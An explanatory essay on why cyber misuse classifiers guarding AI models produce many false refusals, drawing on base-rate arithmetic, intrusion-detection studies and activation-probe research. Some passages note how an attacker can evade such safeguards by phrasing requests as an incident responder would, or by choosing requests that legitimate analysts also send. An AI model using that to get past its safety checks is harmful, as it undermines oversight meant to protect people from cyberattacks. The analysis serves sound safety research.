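# Base rates and false refusals in cyber misuse classifiers

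## What a cyber misuse classifier decides and what it can see

A cyber misuse classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that flags requests or outputs that may help a cyberattack. Companies that offer large language models to the public, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run these classifiers because the newest models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The classifiers also stop people whose job is to investigate attacks and repair the damage, as the companies acknowledge in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A false refusal is a legitimate request that a classifier wrongly flags as misuse and so blocks or sends to a weaker model.

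Suppose an incident responder, a specialist who works on break-ins, finds a file on a hacked server and asks an AI model to "decode this script and list the commands it sends". The criminal who wrote the file could send the same request with the same attachment because the script has stopped working. Each request would be routine for the person making it, but the right answers differ. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware (malicious software) among the benign uses that its classifiers should let through, and debugging malware among the prohibited ones.

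### What forensic work involves

Incident response means finding out how an intruder got in, what they did and whether they are still there, and then getting them out. Much of this work is log analysis. Servers, firewalls and cloud accounts record logins, connections and commands, and the responder puts these records in order to reconstruct what happened. The sequence might be a login with a stolen password at 02:10, a new administrator account at 02:14 and a large upload at 03:40. If the system recorded commands, the log contains the attacker's commands word for word.

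Malware reverse engineering starts with a program that came without its source code or any explanation. The analyst may study the program without running it, by translating its machine code into a readable form and extracting any text it contains. The analyst may also run it on an isolated machine and watch which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. Malware authors often encode or encrypt their programs in layers to get past antivirus software, so much of the work is undoing those layers.

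The script in the example might be a few lines of ordinary code around one very long string of letters and digits. Decoding the string yields a second script, which contacts a remote server every minute and carries out any instructions it receives to list the files in a folder, copy the saved passwords or upload an archive. A server that sends such instructions is called a command and control server. The responder learns from the list of instructions what the intruder could have done on that machine, and therefore what to search for in the logs. The responder also adds the server's address to the firewall's block list and uses it as an indicator of compromise, a trace by which to recognise the same intruder on other machines.

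The responder can't remove the encoded string, the commands and the address first, because they are what needs analysing. Some incidents also involve more than one file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company's AI model-sharing platform that left more than 17,000 logged events to work through.

Some forensic steps involve producing attack material as well as reading it. To learn which flaw let the intruder in, a responder may rebuild the exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw) and run it against a copy of the server. To test a new detection rule, someone has to reproduce the activity it should detect.

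### Where the classifier sits

Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during an interaction. They check the user's requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks and the model's output for potentially harmful material.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the input check runs on every request and covers everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A file can therefore cause a block even when the user's own words would not. This matters for the responder, whose request is nine harmless words with malware attached. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers that resending the same request just produces another refusal, because the refused content is still in the history.

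Some classifiers work from the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. SC Media reports that Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has two-stage safeguards. The first stage screens the activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. OpenAI added activation classifiers with its GPT-5.6 models. Activations may reveal patterns that are hard to detect from the words alone, but the model computes them from the same text and files, so they can't contain facts about the user that the conversation doesn't supply.

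Both a classifier and the main model can turn down a request, since developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. The main model's refusal is part of its written reply and can include an explanation, a question or a partial answer. Bricken and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two kinds of refusal, but Anthropic's API labels both "refusal". A category such as "cyber" in the response shows which classifier was responsible.

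OpenAI tests its models' trained refusals without the production classifiers. For the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it sent prompts designed to get around refusals directly to the main model. OpenAI reports that Astra, its September 2026 model, refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. These figures don't measure how often the classifiers stop an attacker or a responder.

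Because the classifier is separate from the model, a company can replace it, or loosen it for some customers, without changing the model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards.

### What happens after a flag

A block ends the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that the refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer, and that they should discard any partial answer.

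A fallback sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic currently passes flagged cyber requests from its Fable models to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, so it may block the request too. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar measure from early 2026, which rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. How much a fallback hurts the user depends on the task. A weaker model can probably decode one short script, but an incident responder in a long investigation may lose the abilities that made the stronger model worth using.

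With silent monitoring, the system flags a request but still answers it, and any consequences come later. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for companies that build on its models. Automated safeguards monitor for suspicious activity, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend access once traffic passes certain thresholds. OpenAI can also block individual requests from customers with zero data retention, a setting for organisations that don't want their data stored.

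### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence could separate the responder from the malware author: content, context, verified identity and behaviour over time.

Content is the text and files of the exchange. Anthropic bases one of its limits for the model Opus 5 on content. Users can have Opus 5 scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request to scan a compiled program, or binary, may fall back to the weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A classifier can apply this limit without knowing anything about the user.

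Context is what surrounds the request: the user's stated purpose, the other files in the folder, and proof that the user controls the system in question. An attacker can fake some of this much more easily than the rest. Anyone can type "I am responding to an incident", and Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A folder of firewall logs and an incident ticket takes more effort to fabricate, though perhaps not much more for someone with a language model. Proof of control is harder to fake. When applicants for special access use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic has them run a command in their own cloud account, which an outsider without rights there cannot do. This proves control of that account, so it would bear on the responder's request only if the hacked server belonged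 to the same account.

Verified identity means the company has checked who the user is. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, organisations and individuals submit details about themselves and their security work, and Anthropic applies less restrictive classifiers to those it approves. For everyone else, the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. OpenAI also reduces classifier refusals for defenders it has vetted, and lists malware analysis and binary reverse engineering among the tasks that benefit.

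Behaviour over time is the record of an account across many requests. Two users may send the same nine words, but one has spent the week working on server logs, while the other has uploaded six versions of the same script and asked why antivirus software keeps catching it. OpenAI makes some use of such differences. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

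A content-only classifier receives the text and files of an exchange, but no verified information about the user or the account's history. The stated purpose and neighbouring files give it some context, but it cannot verify either.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

A classifier typically gives each request a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by its operator. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The classifier may flag a malicious request (a true positive) or let it through (a false negative, or miss). It may flag a legitimate request (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). The table sorts 1,000 invented requests this way, 100 of them malicious. That share is probably far higher than a public service receives, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

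| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious (90 of 135, or about 67%). People often confuse the last two. In this table, a third of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 5%.

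If the operator lowers the threshold, the classifier flags more attackers but also more legitimate users. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at each threshold.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is from an attacker than from a legitimate user. For a flag in the table, it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Before the flag, the odds that a request is malicious are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds and matches the precision calculated earlier. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

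How strongly the nine-word request suggests an attacker depends on the comparison group. Most of the public never touches malware, so compared with the general public, a request to decode a malicious script may well be evidence of an attacker. It is hardly evidence when the comparison is only with incident responders, who make such requests all day.

A company's count of false positives can differ from its number of false refusals. Anthropic describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". It intends Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, though it acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' day-to-day work. If the classifiers block a professional who is developing an exploit under a signed contract to test a client's network, that is a false refusal but not a false positive by Anthropic's definition.

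A low false positive rate per request can still mean that most sessions are interrupted. If a responder sends 50 legitimate requests in a session and each has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the requests in one investigation resemble each other. The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly on all users. If 40 of the 900 legitimate requests in the table came from incident responders, the classifier could flag all 40 and only five of the other 860, and its false positive rate would still be 5%.

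## Why false alarms dominate when attacks are rare

In the invented table of 1,000 requests, one request in ten was malicious and two flags in three were correct. Attacks are usually far rarer than that. As they get rarer, flags on innocent activity eventually outnumber flags on attacks, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

Researchers first worked through this problem for intrusion detection systems, which scan network traffic or computer logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. The best-known analysis is Stefan Axelsson's. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) sets out the calculation, and a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares it with the performance of real detectors.

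### A 99% accurate test that is usually wrong

Axelsson starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate, meaning it comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. How likely is a patient who tests positive to have it?

A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which often surprises people. If a million people take the test, 100 of them are ill, and 99 of those test positive. The other 999,900 are healthy, but 1% of them, or 9,999 people, also test positive. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct.

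The test is still informative, because a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning it multiplies the odds of disease by 99. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 101. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

### The same arithmetic for break-ins

For intrusion detection, Axelsson imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Each day, the machines log 1,000,000 audit records and there are two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in ten records, a figure Axelsson took from an earlier study of intrusions into Sun computers. So 20 records in 1,000,000 are malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

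Bayes' theorem then gives the precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The term b × d is the share of all records that are malicious and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are legitimate and flagged. The third row below gives the formula's result for a case that falls between Axelsson's.

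| Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

If the records are grouped in tens, there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets one false alarm a day and at most two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the false alarms rise to 100 a day, with still at most two real ones. That second detector is right about 99.9% of innocent events, but Axelsson expects that nobody would pay attention to it.

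The false positive rate f matters much more than the detection rate d because the share of records correctly flagged, b × d, can never exceed the base rate b. Even a perfect detector can correctly flag only 2 of every 100,000 records, while the number of wrong flags grows in proportion to f. Precision exceeds 50% only when f is below roughly b × d, so if attacks become ten times rarer, f must also fall tenfold. To make the odds even, an alarm would have to be about 50,000 times more probable from a malicious record than from an innocent one. This likelihood ratio was 18 in the table of 1,000 requests.

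When the detector raises no alarm, there is almost never an attack, but that is true of any detector at this base rate. One that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure in this field because the huge number of correctly ignored events outweighs the few attacks.

### How the detectors of the day compared

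Axelsson took 70% detection at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 as the standard and marked it on a ROC curve. Every detector's curve runs from 0% detection and 0% false positives, where it flags nothing, to 100% for both, where it flags everything. Axelsson illustrates the second case with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer.

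Flagging half of all events at random gives a detection rate and a false positive rate of 50%, and flagging other random shares fills in the straight line between the two end points. A useful detector has to lie above that line. An operator can also reach any point on the line between two settings of a real detector by choosing at random which setting to apply to each event. If the curve dips below that line, the detector does worse there than a random mixture of its own settings. To meet Axelsson's standard, the curve has to climb almost vertically, reaching 70% detection before the false positive rate has moved visibly away from zero.

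Axelsson then plotted results from three published evaluations, using the most favourable figure wherever they gave a range. The first covered anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine. Their false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The second was a large test of signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, done for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The best of these detectors came close to the standard, and others were at least ten times worse. The third used records of the calls that programs make to the operating system, mostly from machines in live use. On these records, one setting of a learning program called Ripper almost met the standard.

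Several systems had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than required, and some of them still detected less than 70% of attacks. Axelsson estimates the resulting precision at between 0.15 and 0.0015, so about one alarm in 7 was correct at best and about one in 670 at worst.

The DARPA test may also have understated false positive rates. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false positive rates barely changed. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the kind of innocent background traffic. Axelsson couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented access to the data. Any classifier can have this problem, since its false positive rate may be much higher on unfamiliar innocent traffic than on the familiar traffic used to test it.

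Signature designers can also trade missed attacks against false alarms, because a more general pattern matches more variants of an attack but also more innocent activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found this trade-off in practice. Rules that matched a generalised characteristic significantly increased analysts' workload.

### What the calculation leaves open

Axelsson calls the base rates in the calculation subjective because nobody had measured them. The model also treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Axelsson doesn't claim that detectors can't meet the standard, because proving that would take as much work as showing that they can.

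The ten-record unit of analysis is arbitrary too, and changing it can change the base rate greatly. Suppose the detector instead judged each user once a day. If two of 24 users' accounts were used for intrusions each day, the base rate would be 1 in 12, and attacks would no longer be rare. The detector would have a whole day's evidence about each user, but an innocent user would also have a whole day in which to do something odd, so the false positive rate per judgement would probably rise. An AI company must also choose whether to judge requests, sessions or accounts, and waiting for more evidence gives an attacker time to work.

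### Many false alarms are correct matches

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so little used in real intrusion detection when it worked well for product recommendations and spam filtering. Part of their answer was that errors do more harm in intrusion detection. A bad book recommendation does a shop very little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also pointed out that ordinary network traffic varies enormously, and that a system trained to recognise unusual traffic can't necessarily tell whether it is harmful.

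Later studies of security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms, support that last point. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, so it means a precision of 1%, not a false positive rate of 99%. Erbacher found published papers that use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, for the false positive rate, and for other quantities.

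When Alahmadi and colleagues asked what counted as a false positive, analysts separated real detector errors from what one of them called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule matches what it was written to match, but the activity has a legitimate reason. The analyst who used the term said such activity "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would". For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java keeps raising alarms because many companies knowingly run old versions. By contrast, a furniture seller set off an alarm for a database attack every time it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A better-written rule could prevent the furniture alarms but not the Java ones, because the Java rule already identifies the software correctly.

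In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
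| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even the 0.01% overstates how often an alert pointed to a separate attack, because a single break-in, through a database account with no password, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts behind that figure. Despite the many alerts, four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert. Yang and colleagues stress that they studied one centre, with an unusually open research network, and saw only its network alerts.

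The incident responder who uploads a criminal's script is much closer to the Java case than to the furniture case, because the script really is malware. A classifier that became better at recognising malware would flag the responder more reliably.

### Living with false alarms, and silencing them

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system once about half its alarms were false. He took that figure from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had tested it for intrusion detection. Layman and Roden (2023) ran such a test in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, with usable data from 51 participants recruited largely through a university. Each participant judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. 25 of the alarms were false for one group and 43 for the other.

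Both groups caught most of the real attacks, with medians of 83% and 86%. Median precision fell from 0.80 in the first group to 0.33 in the second, which saw a higher share of false alarms and took 40% longer. The difference in base rates explains most of the fall in precision, so the fall is weak evidence that false alarms spoil people's judgement. With equally good judgement in both groups, someone who escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 0.80 in the first and about 0.39 in the second. The extra time is the stronger finding. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show what months of false alarms do to an analyst.

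Real centres are also short of time. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that in December 2025 one centre still had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after filtering, and that each took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, 200 alerts a day would take 33 to 67 hours of analyst time.

The usual remedy is to add an exception to the noisy rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks these exceptions over nine years and 8,234 revisions of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and the paper estimates that 86.7% were still in force after three years. Some exceptions are hard to abuse. If a rule ignores a program in a protected system folder, an attacker needs special privileges to put anything there. But any ordinary program with the right file name could match 64.1% of the exceptions based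 on file paths. An AI classifier that allowed every request mentioning incident response would have an exception that is similarly easy to abuse.

### Language models as a second filter

When a second system screens the output of a first, the first system's precision becomes the second's base rate. An analyst at the supercomputing centre who picks an alert at random starts from a 0.01% chance that it belongs to a successful attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI incident response, gives experienced analysts a detection rate of 85–90% and a rate of 70–80% for correctly dismissing false alarms. These rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 4.5, so an analyst's judgement that an alert is real multiplies the odds by only that much.

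*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were related to attacks. Five standard designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, and they often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. The paper's own design, in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Those figures imply about 11 false escalations, a false positive rate of roughly 1%.

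That would be a big improvement over the human figures, but the sample makes it hard to generalise. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so flagging every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The base rate was 18%, and nearly all the "attacks" were scans, which Yang and colleagues count as failed attempts. If the same error rates held when only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, fewer than 1 in 100 escalated alerts would come from a successful attack.

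A second stage helps most when it uses information the first did not, as these agents do when they search the logs. Both stages of Fable 5's safeguards work from the same text and files.

### From alarms to refusals

The table below shows the results of applying the classifier from the table of 1,000 requests, which has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, to 100,000 requests at different base rates. The base rates are illustrations, not estimates of the share of requests to any AI company that are malicious.

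| Base rate | Malicious requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The classifier flags nearly the same number of legitimate users in every row, but the number of attackers it stops varies.

Axelsson's argument only partly applies to refusals, because a person has to review an intrusion alarm but not an automatic block. A company can refuse 5,000 legitimate requests without tiring its staff, though the refusals still harm users. Low precision therefore doesn't make blocking unworkable in the way it does an alarm system. Whether the blocks are worthwhile depends on setting the threshold by weighing the harm each stopped attack would have done against the harm to legitimate users. Precision matters more directly when a flag leads to a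 more severe penalty than a block. At a base rate of 0.1%, a company that suspended accounts after a single flag would suspend about 55 legitimate users for every attacker.

The base rate also differs between kinds of request. Requests that include live malware are probably malicious much more often than requests in general, so a flag on one of them is more likely to be correct. But within that group, the presence of malware doesn't help separate attackers from analysts.

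## How far a classifier can get on content alone

Attackers and analysts both send requests that contain malware, so a content-only classifier has to tell them apart by something else, such as the wording, the surrounding code or the user's next request. How well it can do this depends on both its quality and how much the two groups' requests differ.

### A million requests

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones, which is far better than the classifier in the earlier tables. It screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. All these numbers are illustrative.

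| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,095 blocked requests, 95 are attacks, so precision is 8.7% and the classifier blocks ten or eleven legitimate requests for every attack it catches. A flag is still strong evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 950. But the odds of an attack start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.5.

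Precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses a base rate of roughly 8%. At that rate, its example detector has a precision of 44%, and the classifier in the table would have a precision of almost 99%. But the 8% covers all malicious queries, and presumably only a small share of those are requests for help with a cyberattack.

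Overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as in intrusion detection. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested whether reasoning before answering helps language models detect unsafe text and invented facts. Reasoning raised their overall accuracy, but at the strictest false positive rates the models caught more when they answered directly.

### Many checks in one session

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and a classifier may check each of them. With 200 independent checks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.005% per check.

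Real errors are not independent. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. They divided recorded agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Because a single false flag can interrupt a whole session, they set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. At that setting, it detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new sessions.

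The reported figures imply that a harmless session had about 13 chunks on average. The classifier flagged 0.8% of those chunks, so if its errors were independent, it would have flagged about 10% of harmless sessions. It flagged only 5.4% of them, which suggests that false alarms tend to fall in the same sessions. When false alarms cluster this way, most users avoid interruptions but a few are interrupted repeatedly. Someone who spends a week on one infected server could well be one of those few.

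Length causes a similar problem within a single request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of detecting cyber misuse from the activations of Google's Gemini models. One design used the highest scores anywhere in the text. It flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because more text meant more chances of a high score. Another design took a weighted average over the whole text. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 88% of the attacks placed in long prompts. Other designs did much better on both counts, so better design can remove much of this error.

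### The limit that content sets

Engineering can't remove all of it. Write P for the distribution of content in offensive requests, meaning how probable each possible combination of text and files is when the sender is an attacker. Write Q for the same distribution in legitimate requests. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set A of possible requests:

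TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A classifier with a fixed threshold splits all possible content into a set F that it flags and a remainder that it lets through. Its detection rate d is P(F), and its false positive rate f is Q(F). Since TV is the largest such gap for any set, the gap for F can't exceed it:

d − f ≤ TV(P, Q)

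Flagging some content at random doesn't help, because the result is only an average of classifiers that each obey the limit.

This is a version of Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics that researchers have applied to detectors of AI-generated material. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states it in nearly the same form, that the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus the total variation distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the distance to argue that detectors of AI text must get worse as language models write more like people. It added that someone trying to escape detection can deliberately shrink the distance by imitation. An attacker does the same thing by wording a request the way an incident responder would.

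The limit applies to every content-only classifier, however large. More training data, a second stage, or access to activations can bring a classifier closer to the limit, but these all work from the same content, so they don't change the distance between P and Q. That distance does depend on the comparison group, because offensive requests differ a great deal from the general public's requests and much less from those of security professionals.

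### A shared pool of requests

Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of offensive requests and 5% of legitimate ones come from a shared pool, in which a request's content doesn't show which kind of user sent it. One example is "Decode this script and list the commands it sends." Suppose also, generously, that the classifier sorts everything outside the pool perfectly.

The classifier can then stop 40% of attacks without any false refusals. The other 60% of attacks are in the pool. To reach 95% detection, the classifier has to stop another 55% of all attacks, so it has to block 55/60 of the pool, or about 92%. It can't distinguish attacks from legitimate requests within the pool, so it also blocks about 92% of the legitimate requests there, which is 4.6% of all legitimate requests.

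The table applies this to the same million requests. The last column is for an analyst who investigates malware all day and whose requests fall in the pool 80% of the time.

| Share of pool blocked | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision | Analyst's requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Half | 70 | about 25,000 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 92% | 95 | about 45,800 | 0.2% | 73% |
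| All | 100 | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 80% |

Within the pool, the classifier refuses about 833 legitimate requests for each attack it stops, and a better classifier can't improve that rate. At 95% detection, it refuses about 73% of the analyst's requests, but fewer than 5% of the average legitimate user's.

A standard benchmark would hardly show the problem, because the total variation distance here is 0.95 and the area under the ROC curve is 0.985. That area is the chance that the classifier scores a random attack above a random legitimate request, counting ties as half. For a service used only by analysts like this one, the distance falls to 0.4 and the area to 0.76. An analyst's request is more likely to come from the pool than an attacker's (80% against 60%), so on that service a pool request is weak evidence that the sender is legitimate.

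Anthropic describes something close to a shared pool in its account of Fable 5's classifiers. For high-risk dual-use work such as developing exploits or moving between machines on a network, it says legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, meaning "who is doing the work, and under what authorization," neither of which a content-only classifier can check.

One reply is that a classifier can look at more than one request. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) made this point against the pessimistic view of AI-text detectors. As a detector receives more independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance between the possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the pool example, an attacker who sends ten requests, each with an independent 60% chance of coming from the pool, has a 0.6% chance of keeping all ten inside it. Otherwise, at least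 one request falls outside the pool and reveals the attacker.

The argument holds only if the requests are independent, but an attacker can choose them. An attacker who knows roughly what the classifier flags can send only requests that an analyst might also send. If the ten requests together also look like an analyst's work, they are no more revealing than one.

### When low precision is worth it

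A precision of 0.2% sounds indefensible, but decision theory can justify it. For any given content, the operator can compare the expected cost of blocking with the expected cost of letting it through. Let p be the base rate and LR the likelihood ratio of the content. The odds that the sender is an attacker are then LR × p/(1 − p). Blocking has the lower expected cost when those odds are greater than the cost of a false block divided by the cost of a miss, which rearranges to:

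LR > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first factor is 9,999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 10.

An attacker's request is 12 times as likely to fall in the pool as a legitimate user's (60% versus 5%). That is above the threshold, so the operator should block the whole pool. Doing so causes 50,000 false blocks and prevents 60 misses, which are as bad as 60,000 false blocks. If a miss were only 500 times as bad as a false block, the threshold would be about 20, and the operator should let the whole pool through and accept a detection rate of 40%. The decision changes when a miss is about 833 times as bad. Reaching 95% detection would mean blocking about 92% of the pool, which is never better than both blocking all of it and blocking none of it. A company that aims for 95% here has therefore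 picked a round number instead of weighing misses against false blocks.

Nobody knows the inputs well. If the true base rate were 1 in 100,000, the threshold would be about 100 instead of 10. The harm from a miss depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, which is hard to estimate when other models offer similar help. Anthropic has said openly that it accepted many false positives in Fable 5's biology safeguards because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

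A false block also harms some users more than others. A student can try again tomorrow, but an incident responder may have an intruder still active on the network. The threshold for the pool depends on the average harm to the legitimate users whose requests are in it, who probably include a much higher share of security professionals than users in general. If a false block harms them twice as much as it harms the average user, the threshold for pool requests rises from 10 to 20, which reverses the decision.

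Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used for this trade-off: 50 for errors on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on benign security requests. The weights apply to error rates, so each one combines the base rate with how serious the error is. Weights of 50 and 5 give a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10 against ordinary traffic, which happens to match the example. Kramár and colleagues gave benign security requests a low weight because they consider it acceptable to flag some of them occasionally. They trained the probes partly on such requests but used none to set the thresholds, so the weight of 2 affected only the final scores.

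### Adding independent evidence

An operator who wants fewer false refusals without missing more attacks needs more evidence. If two pieces of evidence are independent among attackers and also among legitimate users, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

The company could add a second classifier as good as the one that screened the million requests and block only what both flag. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, this would stop 90 of the 100 attacks and block about one legitimate request. The combined likelihood ratio would be 950 × 950, or about 900,000, and precision would rise from 8.7% to almost 99%. If the second classifier always agreed with the first, precision would stay at 8.7%.

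Two classifiers that read the same text will share some mistakes but not all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The scores of an activation classifier and a separate text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the activation and text classifiers also stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. But within a shared pool of requests that both legitimate and malicious users send, neither kind of classifier can tell the users apart by content, and their likelihood ratios don't multiply.

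Evidence from outside the content can shift the odds further. Suppose attackers are 100 times less likely than legitimate users to have a vetted account, a likelihood ratio of 0.01. A pool request from such an account would have a combined ratio of 12 × 0.01, or 0.12, far below the threshold of 10. Even a flag with a ratio of 950 would fall to 9.5, just low enough to let the request through. Conversely, an account history that is 20 times more typical of attackers would raise the ratio for a pool request from 12 to 240. The odds would still be about 40 to 1 that the user is innocent, but the ratio would be far above the blocking threshold instead of just above it.

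The figures for accounts are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the account evidence is independent of the content, which it may not be. If criminals take over vetted accounts to send pool requests, a vetted account is weaker evidence of innocence for those requests.

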